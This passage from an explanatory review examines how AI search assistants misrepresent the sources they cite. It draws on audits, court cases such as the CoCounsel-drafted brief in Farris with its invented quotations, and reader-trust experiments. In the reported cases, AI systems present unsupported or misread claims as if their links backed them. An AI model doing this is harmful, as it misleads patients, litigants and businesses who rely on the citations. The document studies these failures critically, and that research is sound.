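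When asked "should i get double mastectomy", Google answered that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the return of cancer. This is true, but the answer left out the cited page's explanation that the operation is no better at preventing cancer from returning than less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations. Someone deciding on surgery would need that information.

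The results support the claim that these products omit important context and follow the assumptions in a question. The evidence that patients are misled is weaker. Physicians who had seen patients draw harmful conclusions from online health information helped design the searches, but no patients read the answers, and the study did not measure what anyone believed after reading one. Some patients may also want only a list of complications because they have already discussed the operation with a surgeon.

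It is also unclear how much the AI summary adds to the problem. Ordinary search results for "why is hysterectomy dangerous" and "why is hysterectomy safe" would probably differ too. A study could isolate the summary's effect by giving one group of patients the summaries and another the original pages, then comparing what each group understood. The products have also changed since the test, which used a version of Perplexity built on Llama 3.1.

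### Testing support and credibility together

A page can fully support a claim and still be a bad source, so *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) measures support and credibility separately. The researchers took 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, with 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. For each claim they wrote six prompts, three from a user who wants to check it and three from a user who believes it. They collected the resulting 600 conversations per assistant through the public websites in the second half of 2025.

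| Assistant | Claims supported by cited pages | Cited sources rated credible | Conversations with a disinformation source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 75% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 71% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86% | 86% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 74% | 80% | 4% |

Based on the second column, 14–26% of claims are unsupported. That share includes claims that the cited pages contradict and claims they don't address, so it is a broad measure of misgrounding. The audit doesn't report rates for dead links or missing context.

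An automated judge, Llama 3.3 70B, made these decisions from the five most relevant 500-character passages in the cited pages. It could have marked a supported claim as unsupported if the evidence was elsewhere on the page. It could also have been too lenient, because it compared any text without its own citation to all the sources in the conversation. Vykopal and colleagues considered it infeasible to have people grade so many answers, and they chose this judge partly because earlier work had found that it agreed well with people.

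The last column needs some caution because an answer may cite a propaganda site only to explain where a false story began. But if an assistant repeats the story as fact, the judge can still count that claim as supported. About 130 of the sources cited on the war in Ukraine were disinformation sites, and roughly three-quarters of those were linked to Russian propaganda.

The share of supported claims hardly changed with the type of user. For GPT-4o, it was 83% when the user wanted to check the claim and 82% when the user believed it. This is compatible with Wong and colleagues' findings because the two audits measure different things. An assistant can select only pages that agree with the user, report them accurately and still get a perfect score for support.

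### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. An AI start-up called Oumi tested them for the New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026, running 4,326 searches each time. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be difficult for language models.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% of the total to about 40%. Oumi calls the unsupported answers "ungrounded", but they do have links, so Magesh and colleagues' term "misgrounded" fits better.

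A stronger model may draw more of its answers from its training and then add links to pages that don't contain them. This would be a form of post-rationalisation, but the test can't confirm it because outsiders can't see how Google produced the answers. Google may also have changed how it chooses which links to show.

The New York Times also found cases in which Google located the right page but misread it. One overview identified the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction. Another, for a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, found a suitable tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

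Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* adds that Oumi checked the answers with its own AI system, which can also make mistakes. These are good reasons not to treat 56% as the rate for everyday searches, but they explain the increase less convincingly, since both rounds used the same benchmark.

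*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) is a larger audit that used more ordinary searches. Haofei Xu, Umar Iqbal and Jacob Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for nearly 65% of those phrased as questions, according to the university's summary, WashU (2026). The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 verifiable claims and compared them with the cited pages. About 11% of the claims lacked support or contradicted the source.

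The cited websites had higher average credibility scores than the ordinary first-page results for the same searches, but the summaries still misreported some of them. The 11% again combines claims that the sources contradict with claims that they don't support, and it doesn't cover accurate claims that omit important context.

*Cited but Not Verified* found a similar pattern in long research reports, where the links usually work but the claims beside them are less reliable.

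### How often people misreport their sources

Human authors also cite papers for claims that the papers don't support. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined studies that had checked medical journal articles against their references. In this research, a "quotation" is any statement that an author attributes to a source, even without quotation marks. About 17% of the quotations were inaccurate, and roughly half of those errors were serious.

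This is higher than the 11% for AI Overviews and within the range that Vykopal and colleagues found for chat assistants. Unsupported claims are therefore not unique to AI, and it would be unfair to expect an assistant to make no errors. But the comparison doesn't show that assistants cite as accurately as researchers. People judged the quotations in medical articles, while software judged the chat assistants, and a statement in a specialist paper may be harder to summarise than a news story. A direct comparison would need human and AI answers to the same questions, with graders who didn't know which was which.

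### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The table shows why a single error rate for AI search, averaged from these results, would have no clear meaning.

| Audit | Questions | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | News questions | Answers with a significant sourcing problem, including no links | 31% |
| SourceCheckup (GPT-4o with search) | Medical questions | Statements without support | About 30% |
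| Vykopal and colleagues | Claims prone to misinformation | Claims without support in the cited pages | 14–26% |
| Oumi, February 2026 | Difficult factual questions | Correct answers without full support | 56% |
| Washington University | Searches on trending topics | Claims that lack support or contradict the source | About 11% |

The last two rows cover the same product a few weeks apart, but one rate is five times the other. Much of the gap could arise because the Washington University rate is per claim and Oumi's is per answer. The Washington University figures imply about 7,600 overviews with an average of 13 claims each. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.89¹³). If the errors were concentrated in a few overviews, the share could be as low as about 11%. A rate of 11% per claim is therefore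 compatible with Oumi's 56% per answer, even before accounting for the different questions used.

The graders also had different standards. A journalist could mark an answer down for relying on satire or a press release, whereas an automated judge would usually accept either if the text matched. Journalists could also use what they knew about a story to notice missing context. But 22 newsrooms are unlikely to have applied "significant" in exactly the same way.

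Finally, the audits cover several generations of models. GPT-4o appears in three of the audits, so averaging all the results would give this retired model more weight than any current one.

Comparisons between rounds of the same audit are more reliable, because the questions and grading stay roughly the same, but they don't show a consistent trend either. In the BBC's two rounds, significant sourcing problems became less common for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and stayed about the same for Gemini. In Oumi's two rounds, Google's answers became more accurate, but the linked sources became less likely to support those answers.

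## Case reports from courts, companies and public services

Court decisions and news reports sometimes record what happens when someone acts on an assistant's wrong answer, while audits only measure how often assistants get things wrong. Only the first of the four cases below offers good evidence that a system misreported a real source, though all four look that way.

### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

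John Farris pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case in federal court in Kentucky. The judge applied a sentencing rule that increases the penalty for people who lead others in a crime, and Farris appealed. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload the trial documents to CoCounsel, the AI assistant that Thomson Reuters sells with Westlaw, to create a first draft of the brief. Howe told the court that he spent six hours adding to the draft and then prepared a reply brief the same way.

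In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit questioned what the briefs had taken from three real sources.

| Source | What the briefs claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|
| Official commentary on the sentencing rule | It contains a sentence about "mere presence or knowledge of the offense" | The sentence isn't there |
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed a penalty increase, explaining that "simply facilitating the offense" was not enough | The court upheld the increase, and the quotation isn't there |
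| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court removed an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had supervised anyone | The court removed it over a counting method that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The defendant had admitted supervising others, and the quotation isn't there |

These three sources were real, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and two misstated holdings. The judges looked for similar wording in other relevant authorities and found none, so Howe had probably not just attached real quotations to the wrong cases. The invented quotations made the misstated holdings more convincing, because a reader who believed that *Washington* had reversed the increase would expect it to contain a sentence like the one in the brief.

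Howe conceded that AI had produced the quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Farris* as an example of RAG tools hallucinating. That is fair to say of the product as a whole, but the opinion doesn't show which documents CoCounsel retrieved, so the model may have misread the two cases or written about them without seeing their full text.

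The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". According to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*, the file's metadata also listed CoCounsel as the author. The judges then found the false quotations and, in February 2026, ordered Howe to explain them. If he had renamed the file and paraphrased instead of quoting, they would have had much less evidence.

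On 3 April the court removed Howe from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. It held that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". Farris has to wait longer for a decision on his sentence because a new lawyer must write new briefs.

### A disclosure rule that Pennsylvania doesn't have

In May 2026, the legal news site Above the Law reported that Google's AI summary described a Pennsylvania rule that doesn't exist. *Google's AI Summary Invents State Ethics Rules* describes a search for "Pennsylvania AI disclosure lawyers", for which the summary listed mandatory disclosure of generative AI in court filings as a key development. Adding "August 2024" to the search produced the statement that "Pennsylvania mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions".

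Pennsylvania has no statewide rule of this kind. Some judges have issued orders on AI for their own courtrooms, and the state supreme court has a rule for court personnel. In 2024, the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations published a joint ethics opinion that treats AI as a matter of professional competence under existing rules, but the opinion is explicitly advisory.

Brian Alenduff, a consultant who tracks legal rules on AI, believes that the false rule first appeared in a blog post by Paxton, a legal AI vendor. Google listed the post among its sources. The post's entry for Pennsylvania begins "Mandates explicit disclosure of AI use in all court submissions", calls this a filing requirement and dates it to August 2024. Google's summary contains the same ten-word phrase, the same date and the reference to a filing requirement.

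The model almost certainly copied the rule, although the headline uses the word "Invents". The citation is correct, because Paxton's post supports the statement. The same was true of the help page that misprinted the time limit for sheds.

Google's system still erred by presenting a vendor's claim as state law, although ordinary search results further down the same page showed that no such mandate existed. Under Magesh and colleagues' legal standard, the answer is misgrounded because a vendor's blog post isn't a governing authority.

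If Paxton's post was based on the advisory opinion, whoever or whatever wrote the post misread advice as an obligation before Google's model was involved. A second vendor, Twinladder, has published the same wording and could have copied it from either Paxton or Google. Each copy makes the claim look better confirmed to anyone who compares several pages.

Above the Law doesn't name any lawyer who relied on the summary or report that Google corrected it. The most likely harm is modest, since a lawyer who believed the summary would disclose AI use to a court that hadn't asked about it.

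### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to an Air Canada page stating that the airline does not accept requests after the trip.

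Moffatt booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced rate within a week, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had linked to the right page.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for information from its chatbot and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers replied that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

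The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't establish what kind of system the chatbot was. Rivers notes that Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and he describes chatbots only generally, as automated systems that respond to a user's input. The conversation also took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Commentators still often treat the case as an AI error. Sookman (2024), for example, calls the system an "AI chatbot" and contrasts the decision with earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

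An employee may have written a wrong or outdated reply for the chatbot to display, so the case can't count as a RAG failure, or even as a language model's error. Still, a customer lost money because of a wrong answer that linked to the right rule, and a tribunal decided that the link did not excuse the company.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners with city rules. The city built it on Microsoft's cloud platform. Reporters from the non-profit newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that following its advice could lead a business to break the law.

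The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught* (2026) describes some of the errors made by New York City's chatbot. The chatbot told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. It told businesses that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal housing subsidy, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage.

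These answers contradict real rules, but the model may not have misread a source. The search may have missed the relevant law, or the model may have answered from its training data. The reporters found the errors by asking their own questions, and The Markup names no business that acted on the advice.

City officials knew about the risk. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, on the Air Canada case. "That can't happen to government," he told a panel. The city kept the chatbot online after the first report. It improved some answers, seemed to limit the questions the chatbot would take, and warned users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. That warning undercut the chatbot's purpose, since its users were business owners who wanted to know what the law required.

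In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended". City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed in July that it was gone.

### What the court database counts

Four cases can't show whether invented sources are more common than misread ones. The largest collection that might help is *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated errors, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data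 company.

Charlotin records the kinds of error in each case. "Fabricated" usually means a case that doesn't exist, but it also covers invented laws and exhibits. "False quotes" and "misrepresented" mostly concern real cases. The table counts the 50 newest decisions in two copies of the database, one from January 2026 and one from late May. Most decisions involve more than one kind of error.

| Error listed | January 2026 | May 2026 |
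|---|---|---|
| Fabricated material | 47 | 42 |
| False quotations | 10 | 14 |
| Misrepresented material | 17 | 28 |
| Misrepresented material, nothing fabricated | 1 | 2 |

Misrepresentation is common in these decisions but almost always appears alongside an invented source. It was the only error listed in just one of the 100 decisions, *Butler v. Fidelity*, and the court responded with a warning. *Farris* is unusual by this measure because the errors the judges identified all concerned real authorities.

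Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. In Canada, Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate database had 284 decisions on 4 November, 230 of which involved non-existent rulings.

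The number of reported cases varies by source. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, but Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw had attached a similar one to 797. The trend is also uncertain. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the worldwide number of court cases with AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. That could mean that lawyers have become more careful, or that judges have become less inclined to write about the problem.

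### Why misread cases go uncounted

An AI error enters the database only if someone notices it, shows that it is wrong and connects it to AI, and a court discusses it in a decision. An invented case is more likely than a misread one to meet each of these conditions.

A quick search of a legal database settles whether a cited case exists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that checking a quotation or a holding requires the opinion itself, which may be behind a paywall. Even after reading the opinion, lawyers may disagree about what it stands for.

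Invented cases are also clearer evidence of AI use than misstated real ones. They were very rare before language models, while lawyers have always stretched real cases to suit their arguments. A judge who sees a misstated holding may reject it as a weak argument without mentioning AI. The difference matters because courts often have to infer that a lawyer used AI. In Vaquill's count of 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in another 145.

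Misrepresented cases seldom appear in these reports without invented ones, perhaps because a judge who finds an invented case then checks the brief's other citations and discovers the misread ones. If a brief contains only misread cases, the judge may have no reason to check them.

One entry shows how misreadings can go uncounted. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court didn't determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained AI errors. Charlotin ran the brief through his own citation checker, which flagged at least two invented items and several misrepresentations. The entry lists one fabricated case and no misrepresentations. The checker may have been wrong about some of the misrepresentations, and Charlotin has an interest in promoting it, but no court had examined them.

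The effect on the totals is simple to work out. Let I be the number of invented citations that people file and M the number of misrepresented ones. Let p and q be the chances that an error of each kind ends up in the count. Then:

reported ratio = (I × p) ÷ (M × q)

In LawDistrict's figures, invented citations are reported about twice as often as misrepresented ones. If an invented citation is twice as likely to be caught and reported, the two errors are equally common in the filings. If it is ten times as likely, misrepresented citations are about five times as common. Nobody knows how likely either error is to be caught and reported, so either could be more common.

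The database also covers much more than AI search tools. In the United States, 885 of its entries involve people without a lawyer. Among the 117 entries involving lawyers that name a tool, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Some of the misrepresented cases may therefore come from models that were working without retrieved documents. The mix of errors depends partly on which tools people use, and the Stanford and Yale test suggests that tools with search produce fewer invented cases.

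Controlled experiments don't rely on courts to detect errors, but they can also miss some errors. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the same Princeton team gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The rate of hallucinated citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers counted only cases that don't exist and names that don't match their citations. They call their figures a lower bound because they left out real cases cited for claims those cases don't support.

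To compare the two kinds of error fairly, researchers would need a random sample of AI-assisted filings, including those that nobody had challenged. They would have to read every cited case, as researchers did with cited papers in the studies of medical journals. They would also need to know which filings involved AI, and lawyers don't always disclose that.

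## Experiments on citations and readers' trust

Farris's lawyer did not properly check the draft appeal, so its invented quotations reached the Sixth Circuit. This case involves only one reader. To find out how readers usually respond to citations, researchers can show different people the same answer with good links, bad links or no links, and compare their reactions.

### Trust, acceptance and accuracy

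Researchers measure readers' reactions to citations in three ways that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is the rating a reader gives, such as 8 out of 10. Acceptance is whether she adopts the answer, and accuracy is whether her final decision is right.

The resident might rate the wrong reply about her shed poorly but still get a permit to be safe. Another resident might trust the reply completely but discover the exception when she opens section 4 to find out how to apply. Rejecting a correct answer is also a mistake, so lower acceptance isn't always an improvement. To measure overreliance, which means accepting wrong answers, researchers have to know which answers are wrong and what readers did with them.

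### Links and stated trust

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether linked citations make people trust an answer more. In March 2024, the researchers asked 303 paid participants to type any ten questions into a website. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences at most. Each group saw zero, one or five citations with every answer, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

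ChatGPT wrote its answers without access to the cited pages. The website then entered each finished answer into Google and attached the top results, so every citation was unfaithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, even when the page supported the answer. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 87 got random links from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance. A regression, which estimates the separate effect of each factor, gave this result after adjusting for age, education and other traits:

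change in trust = 0.394 × (has a citation) − 0.268 × (the citation is random)

Each bracket is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. A relevant citation therefore raised trust by about 0.39 points and a random one by about 0.13.

The abstract says that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but the paper doesn't report a test of the 0.13-point difference for random citations. The group sizes and the spread of the ratings imply a standard error of roughly 0.11, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. The experiment supports a small effect for relevant links but leaves the effect of random ones in doubt.

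*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, run in March and April 2024 with an analysis plan registered in advance. The 4,927 participants were meant to represent US adults, but only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of the adult population. They read Google's AI answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated each answer on accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the average of these ratings was their trust score, from 1 to 7.

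Everyone read answers with the same wording, but the presentation differed between randomly assigned groups. The table compares three of the groups with people who saw a plain AI answer without links.

| Presentation | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with uncertain statements highlighted | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Same text, labelled as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |

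The paper's claim that people trust AI search less than ordinary search is based on the last row. To check their results, Li and Aral reshuffled the participants among the groups 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. This happened in 27% of the reshuffles for trust in ordinary search, so that result is weak. The results for willingness to share (2.4%) and trust with links (3.0%) are stronger. People therefore seem less willing to share a text if they believe that AI wrote it, but it is unclear whether they trust it less. The "ordinary search" group also saw a single summary styled like a Google snippet, not the usual page of results from different websites.

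In the group that saw links, the researchers replaced one link with a bad one in some answers. For five queries the bad link was broken, and for two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. Li and Aral conclude that links increase trust even when they are invalid.

That conclusion is reasonable for broken links, at least when an answer has only one. For irrelevant pages, the estimated change was −0.01 with a standard error of 0.07, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to +0.12. At the low end of that range, an irrelevant page would cancel the whole gain from adding links.

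### How often readers check

Bad links can mislead people because they rarely check citations. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, pointing the mouse at a citation showed the link's web address, and the researchers counted this as checking. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and 42% of participants checked at least once. Among those who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

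*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recorded whether people opened links. In September 2023, its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most could see answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, with its links, and everyone could use other resources. A third experiment, Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, was a pilot presented at a workshop in November 2025. Its six participants answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot and could click a "View Source" button.

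| Experiment | What counted as checking | Share of cited answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Pointing at a citation to see its address | 10% |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening at least one link | 31–35%, depending on the group |
| Sohn and colleagues | Clicking "View Source" | 50% |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the variation. Ding and colleagues' participants only had to rate the answers, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. Participants in the other two experiments were asked for a correct answer, and those in the experiment with the highest rate could not search elsewhere. Someone who reads an AI summary out of idle curiosity may behave more like Ding and colleagues' participants, while a patient with a worrying symptom may check more than participants in any of the three experiments.

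People also report more checking than they do. Kim and colleagues' participants said that they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64–72% of the answers, about twice the rate at which they opened any. Some may have exaggerated, while others may have counted reading the list of links. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI's answer, he or she assumed that the answer was right. (The paper's main table puts the clicking rate at only 3–7%, but those are a statistical model's estimates for a typical participant and question, not the actual share.)

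Li and Aral don't provide a comparable rate of clicks on links because they counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating scales. Adding links produced about one extra click for every three answers. People also spent about six seconds longer on each answer, which is enough time to glance at a source but hardly enough to find an exception in it.

### Does checking lower trust?

Ding and colleagues found that people checked citations more often when they trusted an answer less. In their abstract, they describe this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which could suggest that checking caused the distrust.

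Doubt may come before checking, since a reader who already distrusts an answer has more reason to check it. The researchers' own theory predicts this. They follow the philosopher Annette Baier in treating trust as a willingness not to monitor someone, as when a customer leaves a mechanic to work unsupervised. A third factor could also explain the link between checking and lower ratings. For example, an odd or badly written answer might lower a reader's rating and make her look at the source, even if nothing in the source affected her opinion.

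The researchers didn't control who checked, so their data can't separate these explanations. They found no significant fall in a person's trust in later answers after that person pointed at a random link. A better test would randomly require some readers to open the source before they rate the answer.

Sohn and colleagues come closer to showing that people respond to what they find in a cited source. Half of the chatbot's answers came with a page that supported them and half with a page on an unrelated subject. When participants opened the source, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting page but only 16% of those with an unrelated page, so at least some readers apparently notice a mismatch when they look.

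Across all trials, including those in which participants did not open the source, the difference was much smaller. Participants accepted 57–63% of answers with matching sources and 50–60% of those with unrelated ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the results for opened sources. If every trial counts equally, participants must have accepted nearly all answers with unopened unrelated sources but only about 62% of those with unopened matching sources, even though they should not have been able to tell the two apart without opening them. With six participants, the averages may be too unstable to support any firm conclusion.

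The pilot also doesn't show whether checking led to better decisions. The chatbot was right half the time, and a correct answer could cite an unrelated page. A participant who rejected such an answer because of its citation would have responded sensibly but still got the question wrong.

### Decisions based on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured accuracy directly, using eight questions chosen so that Copilot answered four correctly and four incorrectly. The table shows how often participants got the answer right, with and without access to Copilot. The figures are estimates from statistical models, and the researchers had not originally planned to break them down by Copilot's accuracy.

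| | Copilot was right | Copilot was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| Participants with Copilot's answers | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |

Access to Copilot improved accuracy by about 11 points when it was right and reduced it by about 32 when it was wrong. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the assistant is right. If c is the share of questions it gets right, access helps on balance when:

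10.6 × c > 31.7 × (1 − c)

This is true when c is above about 75%. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant the same way, but they might rely on it more and catch even fewer of its errors.

Copilot's answers contained links, and participants could search the web themselves, but most of those with Copilot did not. The researchers estimate that 93% of people without AI searched the web for a typical question, compared with 19% of those who saw Copilot's plain answers. The links didn't prevent overreliance. It is unknown whether they reduced or increased it, because nobody in the experiment saw Copilot's answers without them.

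*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared AI search with ordinary search. In spring 2023, ninety participants chose between two cars at a time for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space, with the rear seats folded down, relative to its length. Some participants used ordinary search, and others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The tool gave no citations, so the experiment concerns overreliance in general.

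The AI group took 1.6 minutes per decision, and the search group took 3.4. On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up. On that pair, 93% of the search group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group.

As with the misapplied shed rule, the model gave a real measurement of the right car, but one taken under the wrong condition. Many participants copied the whole question into the tool, received a wrong comparison and accepted it. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again to check it. The 11 participants who asked four or more separate questions all got accurate figures and chose correctly.

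At the end, the two groups rated their results about equally reliable, and the AI group enjoyed the task more, even though about half of the AI group had just made a wrong choice. Measuring only stated trust would not have revealed the difference between the tools.

### Warnings in words and colours

If people rarely check on their own, a warning might prompt them to do so. In two of Kim and colleagues' groups, half of Copilot's answers began with an expression of doubt. One group saw first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

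The first-person wording raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8% and reduced how often participants agreed with Copilot from 81% to 75%. The impersonal wording raised accuracy to 67.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. With the first-person wording, people were also less inclined to use the system in future, but their ratings of its competence and honesty barely changed.

The researchers placed the phrases at random on right and wrong answers, so a phrase gave no information about whether an answer was correct, and the gain must have come from greater caution. On questions Copilot got wrong, people in the first-person group were right 52.0% of the time when the phrase was present and 43.6% when it was absent. Both figures are higher than the 33.0% for AI users who never saw such a phrase, which suggests that the doubt carried over to answers without one. But people without any AI still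 did better, at 64.7%.

The six participants in Sohn and colleagues' pilot opened the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. This difference is consistent with greater caution, though the sample is tiny. Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of the wording on how often people opened links, although some of their participants said the doubt had prompted them to click on the sources or search for themselves.

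Readers can't tell from a general expression of doubt which part of an answer to check. In a second experiment, with 120 participants, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted individual measurements in the answers instead. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, and the tool coloured a measurement red if that probability was 50% or lower. One group of participants also saw the more probable measurements in green, and another saw no colours.

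When the model gave wrong figures for the last pair of cars, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those with red highlighting alone and 58% of those with both colours. Most people who saw the colours asked at least one more question before they decided, while most of those without them decided after one question. The colours had no clear effect on how reliable participants thought the tool was.

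The experiment was unusually favourable to highlighting. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair. The wrong figures therefore tended to appear in red and the correct ones in green, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. A real assistant can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and may repeat it when asked again.

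This kind of highlighting also seems poorly suited to catching misread sources. The wrong reply about the shed gives the correct figure of 10 square metres, and a model that had just read section 4 would likely assign that figure a high probability. The figure would then appear in green, even though the reply wrongly concludes that the resident needs a permit.

Li and Aral used a different kind of highlighting, marking statements in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online and in green if the statement had a valid reference. Trust fell overall, and it was 0.34 points lower when people saw only the orange marks than when they saw both colours. Li and Aral claim in the abstract that highlighting reduces trust "whether that confidence is high or low", but no group saw only green marks, so the experiment can't show their separate effect.

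Lower trust may have been the right response to statements that other sources contradicted. Li and Aral did not ask participants to make a decision with a right answer, so their results can't show whether the highlighting helped. The experiments that measured accuracy suggest warnings can help, but many participants still accepted wrong answers.

### Bad citations that were easy to spot

Readers who don't notice a broken link are unlikely to notice that the assistant has misread a source. Even readers who reject an unrelated page may accept a relevant one that the assistant has misread. The table shows which faults the participants had a chance to find.

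| Experiment | Citation problem | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Random links from other people's questions | Usually the web address |
| Li and Aral | One broken link or one irrelevant page | Opening the link |
| Sohn and colleagues | A working link to an unrelated page | Opening the page |
| Kim and colleagues | Real links beside wrong answers, with no grading of whether the pages supported them | Reading the pages or searching elsewhere |
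| Spatharioti and colleagues | No citations | Asking again or searching elsewhere |

None of these experiments deliberately paired a relevant page with an answer that misinterpreted it. Opening the link to such a page could increase a reader's confidence in the answer, as it might for the resident who opens section 4 and stops at its first sentence. The title alone would have reassured the participant who relied on link titles.

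Some of the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment may have misrepresented their sources. One participant disagreed with Copilot because "the answer seemed to contradict the links given", so careful readers can catch such errors. But the researchers didn't compare the wrong answers with the linked pages, so we can't tell how many readers missed such a contradiction.

Li and Aral found two real examples by accident while collecting Google's answers. The answer about government policy to fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about deflation. The answer about vaccines said that a booster every ten years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. They left both answers out of their comparison of good and bad links because they had no matching versions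 with valid sources.

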